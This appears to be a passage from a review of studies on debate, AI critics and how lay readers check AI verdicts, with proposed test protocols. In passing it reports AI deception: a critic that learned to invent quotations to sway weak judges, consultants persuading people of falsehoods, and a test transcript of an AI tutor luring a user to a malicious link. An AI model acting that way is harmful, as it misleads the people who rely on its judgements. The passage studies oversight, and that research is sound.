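Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Participants judged such claims before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. They could question the models, which had reference sources to cite. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind, and each session took about 11 minutes. (They also tested climate claims, but only with language models as judges.)

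| Participants | Debate: before and after (%) | Consultancy: before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate helped both people with mainstream views and sceptics by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was large for the mainstream group but not statistically significant for sceptics (p = 0.2).

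The consultant persuaded people whether or not it was right. When it argued for the truth, 74.7% of the people who had started out wrong ended up right, but when it argued for a falsehood, only 49.3% of those who had started out right stayed right.

However, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which is far more often than a good model would choose it. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that people were right about 84% of the time after a truthful consultant and 37% after an untruthful one. If p is the share of claims on which the consultant is right, consultancy matches debate when

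0.84p + 0.37(1 − p) = 0.70,

which gives p ≈ 0.70. If people responded in the same way to a better consultant, one that was right 90% of the time would leave them right about 79% of the time, more than debate did. Debate is therefore most attractive when the model is often wrong, or when the reader has reason to think that it may be trying to deceive them.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues made the comparison fairer by letting the model choose its own answer. In their consultancy, the model then defends that answer. Their debate adds a critic that reads the answer and may agree or disagree with it. The judge, always a weaker model from the same family, sees the whole problem and decides whether the answer is correct. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from coloured grids.

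*When does debate help a weak judge?* found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its objection as a claim to verify, not testimony to summarise. The table combines the changes in accuracy from the June 2026 rewrite with figures from the original post on how often the judge did some checking of its own. The checking figures cover only cases where the judge reached the right verdict.

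| Debater and judge | Task | Change in accuracy with a critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic (%) | Judge checked, with critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +10.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +10.8 | 88 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +7.6 | 99 | 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.3 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | +0.6 | 67 | 53 |

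The critic significantly improved accuracy in the first three pairings but not in the last two. Where it helped, it mostly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers, without making the judge reject many more right ones.

In the last two pairings, the judge checked less once it had a critic to read. The original post gives an example from gpt-oss in which a program worked for every input from 1 upwards but failed at 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge drew up a table of checks, but the row for 0 referred to a special rule that the program didn't contain. It then dismissed the objection with high confidence, without having compared it with the code.

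Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the two conditions occurred together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The gpt-oss pair, which gained almost nothing on code, gained 5.0 points on mathematics problems that the researchers added in June.

Even the better judges may have relied on the critic more than the table suggests. On code, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is probably because critics make mistakes on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were likely "rubber stamping" the critic, even though the prompt told them to verify the solution themselves.

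### What a designer should take from this

For most readers, a single short objection is a better starting point than a full debate. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the judge did as well with the critic's first message as with several rounds of argument. Jain and colleagues' much longer one-turn debate had no significant effect on readers' accuracy. The critic should name the disputed step and explain how to test it, as the critic of the tree program did. A limit of about 100 words leaves room for this and gives the critic less opportunity to win by length.

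The critic also needs to be able to agree that an email is genuine, because a critic rewarded only for winning will attack genuine emails too. A website owner who reads a forceful attack on every message may soon ignore the attacks or distrust real notices. A developer could reward the critic when the reader judges a message correctly, but Kenton and colleagues' critic learned slowly from a similar reward, so this may take a lot of training.

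Before using a critic, a developer should check whether it judges the artifacts better than the intended readers do. If it doesn't, a longer exchange is unlikely to help. Taking the critic from a different model family may also help, since two copies of the same model could overlook the same flaw. Elasky and colleagues only paired models from the same family, so their results don't show how much this would help.

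Finally, a debate can persuade a judge who hasn't checked anything. Suppose the owner reads both sides on the ICANN email and decides it is fraudulent because one model quoted ICANN's warning. The verdict is right, but a made-up quotation would have persuaded the owner just as well, and Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to make up quotations when the judge was weak. The system should therefore confirm quotations automatically and ask the owner to find the warning on ICANN's own website before deciding. A developer can't tell from the verdict alone whether the owner did so, and has to record whether the owner visited the site to find out.

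## Testing whether lay readers can tell right verdicts from wrong ones

Readers who check a model's evidence and readers who just believe the model reach different conclusions only when the model is wrong. To find out whether an explanation gets readers to check the evidence, a developer therefore has to show them wrong verdicts as well as right ones, and defend both equally well.

### What ratings leave out

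It is easier to ask people whether they found an explanation clear, useful or trustworthy, but their responses can be badly misleading. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 members of the public checked answers, such as where a study took place, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

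The researchers report how many judgements were right and how many answers people accepted. From these figures we can work out how people did on right and wrong answers separately. If r is the share of right answers they accepted and w the share of wrong answers they rejected, then

- accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3w
- acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w).

With explanations, accuracy was 80.8% and acceptance 86.5%, so r is about 0.98 and w about 0.41. The last two rows of the table come from this calculation.

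| Measure | Full article | Paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Usefulness of the help (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Confidence in own judgement (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Right answers accepted (%) | 91 | 84 | 98 |
| Wrong answers rejected (%) | 74 | 81 | 41 |

People shown explanations were the fastest, trusted the AI most and felt as confident as anyone else, but they caught only half as many wrong answers as people shown paragraphs. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08), so measuring only that would also have missed most of this gap. The prompt told the explaining model to justify each answer, so a model free to disagree might have done less harm.

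Readability scores are an even weaker measure of whether people can tell if a verdict is right, because a false accusation can be as easy to read as a true one.

### A test protocol

The participants should lack the relevant expertise, and a developer should confirm this with a few questions. The volunteers who did well with PiMRef's phishing alerts had backgrounds in computing and had just taken a tutorial.

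For each artifact, the developer prepares a right verdict and a wrong one, with defences of similar length and polish, and randomly chooses which one each reader sees. Without this pairing, the wrong verdicts may all concern the hardest artifacts. The wrong verdicts should include both false reassurances and false accusations. Some should be the system's own mistakes, and others should come from a model told to deceive. The developer should report results for these two kinds separately, since readers may catch one and miss the other.

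The developer then assigns readers at random to at least four groups.

| What the group sees | What its results measure |
|---|---|
| The artifact alone | How well readers judge without help |
| The artifact and a bare verdict | How far they follow the system without reasons |
| The artifact and the evidence, without a verdict | What the evidence contributes |
| The artifact, the verdict and the full explanation | How the finished system performs |

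If readers with the full explanation reject no more wrong verdicts than readers with the bare verdict, the explanation isn't helping them catch errors, even if they like it. A fifth group could see an explanation with no relevant information, because in the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, highlighting random words produced most of the gain that highlighting influential words did.

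Readers should rate how likely the artifact is to be untrustworthy before they get any help, after they read the explanation, and after they have had time to check it. Committing to an answer first may make readers more critical of the explanation, as in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, so some readers should skip the first rating.

The question should be about the artifact. Warren and colleagues first asked people whether a claim was true, but early participants read the evidence and paid little attention to the AI system, so the researchers instead had participants choose between using the system's prediction and doing more research. That suited a study of how people use AI advice, but choosing to do more research doesn't show what a reader believes.

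The developer also needs to log whether each reader made a check that could have exposed the error and what they concluded from it, not just which pages they opened. Dissanayake and colleagues logged programmers' actions and eye movements, and found that the programmers missed silent defects in different ways. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and some had that evidence in front of them but misread it. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, a generic check that every wrong verdict would pass has a q of 1, and misreading the result lowers c.

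The analysis has to include readers who check nothing. Irons and colleagues excluded articles on which people seemed not to have used the help, and replaced participants who repeatedly seemed not to use it. That makes sense for comparing kinds of help, but it removes the people who would be most likely to accept a scam. The time limit should also be realistic. Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds per solution, while Rahman and colleagues' debates took about 11 minutes, and few people would spend 11 minutes on an email.

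### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave people much more time. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. The researchers wrote or reworded them so that people couldn't find the answers by searching for the exact question.

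Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and estimated again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and gave a last estimate.

Half the participants also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. A longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), gives an example. The task was to translate "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed by one word. GPT-4 suggested looking up both words, which a beginner can do. It also suggested investigating whether any nuances or idioms in Lojban might matter, but 20 minutes is hardly enough time for a beginner to do that.

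The guidance did not help. People who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for those who didn't (p = 0.19). Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%, so people did no better after about 16 hours of research each than if they had simply trusted it. An exploratory analysis suggests the guidance made people slower to believe GPT-4 when it was right but no slower when it was wrong.

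People were also more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research than just after reading them, even when the answers were wrong. This was true even of the 39 participants who earned an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer. Participants' comments suggest a reason. One who had accepted a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". But failing to find a contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one, and many of these searches had little chance of doing so. Domain experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

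The longer version also describes ten people who used web search without AI. They too averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show much, but seeing GPT-4's answers may have pulled both good and bad researchers towards GPT-4's own score.

Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple methods and two-option questions they tested. They say the bias might be weaker with better methods, or where judging is easier, for instance because the judges are experts. The questions also differed from one another much more than the participants did. With only 12 wrong answers, choosing another 12 could have noticeably changed the result. A developer would therefore gain more by adding artifacts than by adding readers. GPT-4 is also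 old now, and a current model would probably suggest better questions.

The result applies most directly to verdicts that take expertise to judge. The ICANN email is easier to judge, because a single page on ICANN's website largely settles the question. But an owner who searches only for general advice about renewal notices could find nothing against the email and feel reassured.

### An earlier success that may have been deference

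Recchia and colleagues began their project because an earlier result had looked much better. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who questioned a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before an incorrect one. They did best when they sent none. This suggests a simpler strategy of answering if you know the answer and otherwise copying the model's answer.

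A person working with a model can score higher than either would alone, even if the person never evaluates anything the model wrote. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55%. A model is right 70% of the time, both overall and on the questions the person doesn't know. If the person copies the model's answers to those questions, the score rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%. As models learn more, there will be fewer questions on which the person can contribute.

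The transcripts don't prove that people did this, since hard questions could have caused both longer conversations and more mistakes. Recchia and colleagues claim only that deference may explain some of the gain. They didn't find this pattern on questions about long stories, where people had too little time to read the text and so rarely knew the answer themselves.

They also ran a preliminary experiment in which 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about topics they were unlikely to know. The model alone scored 75%. Half the people, chosen at random, first saw its arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, not significantly different from the model, while the other half scored 69%, significantly worse than the model.

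This is why the test protocol needs a group that sees only the verdict. Choosing artifacts that readers can't judge from what they already know also helps, because otherwise a good score may reflect their knowledge rather than the explanation.

### Gains where the model was already right

The problem persisted with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested lay raters on a wide range of material, including factual questions, long stories and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. They picked the items on which the model was least confident and showed raters its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

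On the 46 items the model answered correctly, this raised the raters' accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%, a gain of 17.4 points. On the 76 it answered wrongly, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, but the 5.3-point gain was not significant (95% interval −2.2 to 12.7). Raters adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they could distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones only slightly.

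The asymmetry fits what Irons and colleagues found, but it is uncertain, because one gain being significant and the other not doesn't show that the two differ. The p-value for the difference is about 0.09, by a rough calculation from the published intervals. The researchers also allowed all raters to search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so the "unassisted" scores may reflect some AI help. A developer could avoid this by recording raters' screens, as Recchia and colleagues did.

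Xu and colleagues also tried having the model split each item into smaller questions and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link in a conversation about gardening. The model produced ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and cats, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. This method got all of the deception items wrong, though there were only a few. As with GPT-4's research questions, people could hardly find a problem that the model had not directed them to.

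On the deception transcripts, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so it also couldn't be used to tell where people were needed. A developer who plans to show verdicts only when the system is confident would have to test its confidence scores on the kind of artifact it will be used for.

### When most artifacts are sound

Developers can't use test results to predict how a system will perform in use unless they account for how common bad artifacts are. Suppose a mail filter scans 10,000 messages, of which 2% are bad. It flags 95% of the bad messages and 5% of the sound ones. Readers then check each flag and uphold 90% of the correct flags and 20% of the wrong ones.

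| Stage | Bad messages | Sound messages | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Flagged by the filter | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| Upheld by readers who check | 171 | 98 | 64% |
| Upheld by readers who uphold everything | 190 | 490 | 28% |

Only 28% of the filter's flags are right, even though the filter seems accurate, because sound messages far outnumber bad ones. The readers' checks raise this to 64%. They clear 392 sound messages that the filter had wrongly flagged, but they also let 19 bad ones through.

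If readers uphold every flag, they add nothing, and 72% of the messages they reject are genuine. The same is true if they study every flag carefully but uphold right and wrong ones at the same rate, such as 60%. How much readers help depends on the ratio of the two rates. The odds that a flagged message is bad are 190 to 490, and readers who uphold 90% of right flags and 20% of wrong ones multiply those odds by 90/20, or 4.5.

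Now suppose the developer tests the same system on a set in which half the messages are bad. The filter flags 4,750 bad messages and 250 sound ones, so readers who uphold every flag judge 95% of the flags correctly. Readers who check judge only 89.5% correctly, because they wrongly dismiss 475 correct flags and catch only 200 mistaken ones. In the real inbox, readers who check would judge about 83% of the flags correctly, and those who uphold every flag about 28%. A developer should therefore report separately how often readers uphold correct flags and how often they dismiss mistaken ones, and apply both rates to the mix of artifacts expected in use.

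The rates can also change with the mix. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones, a larger share than when half the cells were cancerous. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because most individual judgements of the cancerous cells were wrong. A half-and-half test is an efficient way to compare explanations, but the developer should follow it with a longer test that uses a realistic mix.

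### Testing again after practice and model changes

Test results also go out of date. Jain and colleagues' quotations stopped helping raters who had gained experience. Long use can make people worse at judging without help. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), help from an AI system immediately raised people's accuracy by 21%, but by the fourth week their unaided judgement was 15.3% worse than at the start. A repeated test should therefore have people judge some artifacts without help. It should also include a group that never uses the system, since boredom could lower scores over a month.

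Feedback during a test can also change how readers judge. In a field experiment on a platform for labelling medical images, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% in the images people had to label, but varied it in the practice images, where people learned whether their answers were right. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half the practice images showed them. The same approach might make readers of phishing warnings more alert, but if a developer gives such feedback during a test, the results may not apply to readers who haven't had it.

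New models make different mistakes, so the ways people catch an older model's errors may not work on them. In the preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5, people gave 72 correct answers on questions where the model's initial answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found that in 40 of these cases, people had got the model to contradict itself or had pieced the answer together from several replies. They point out that these methods wouldn't work on a model whose wrong answers are consistent, or on one that is skilled at deception.

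A better model also raises the score that readers can get by deferring to it. If Irons and colleagues' rates stayed the same while the share of right answers rose from 70% to 95%, people with explanations would be correct about 95% of the time and people with paragraphs about 84%. The explanations would look clearly better, but readers would still miss 59% of the errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the missed errors could cause.

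### Comprehension audits

Logs and ratings don't show what a reader understood. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing understanding directly, but their proposal is for researchers at AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question the researchers responsible for it, at short notice and for up to about 90 minutes. The researchers could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had filled the gaps in their understanding. Nobody has piloted the idea yet.

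The auditors would examine only a sample. If a quarter of all work would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance.

A developer could use the same method with lay readers. After someone judged an email, an interviewer would hide the explanation and ask what they checked, what they found and what would have changed their mind. The answers could reveal readers who took a search that found nothing as confirmation, which a log of visited pages would not show. But the interview can't replace a test that includes wrong verdicts, because someone who believed a clear but false explanation may be able to repeat it perfectly.

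The interview would also have to come as a surprise, because readers who expected it would probably check more than they do at home. Bodkin and colleagues similarly expect audits to make researchers more careful, and cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify them.
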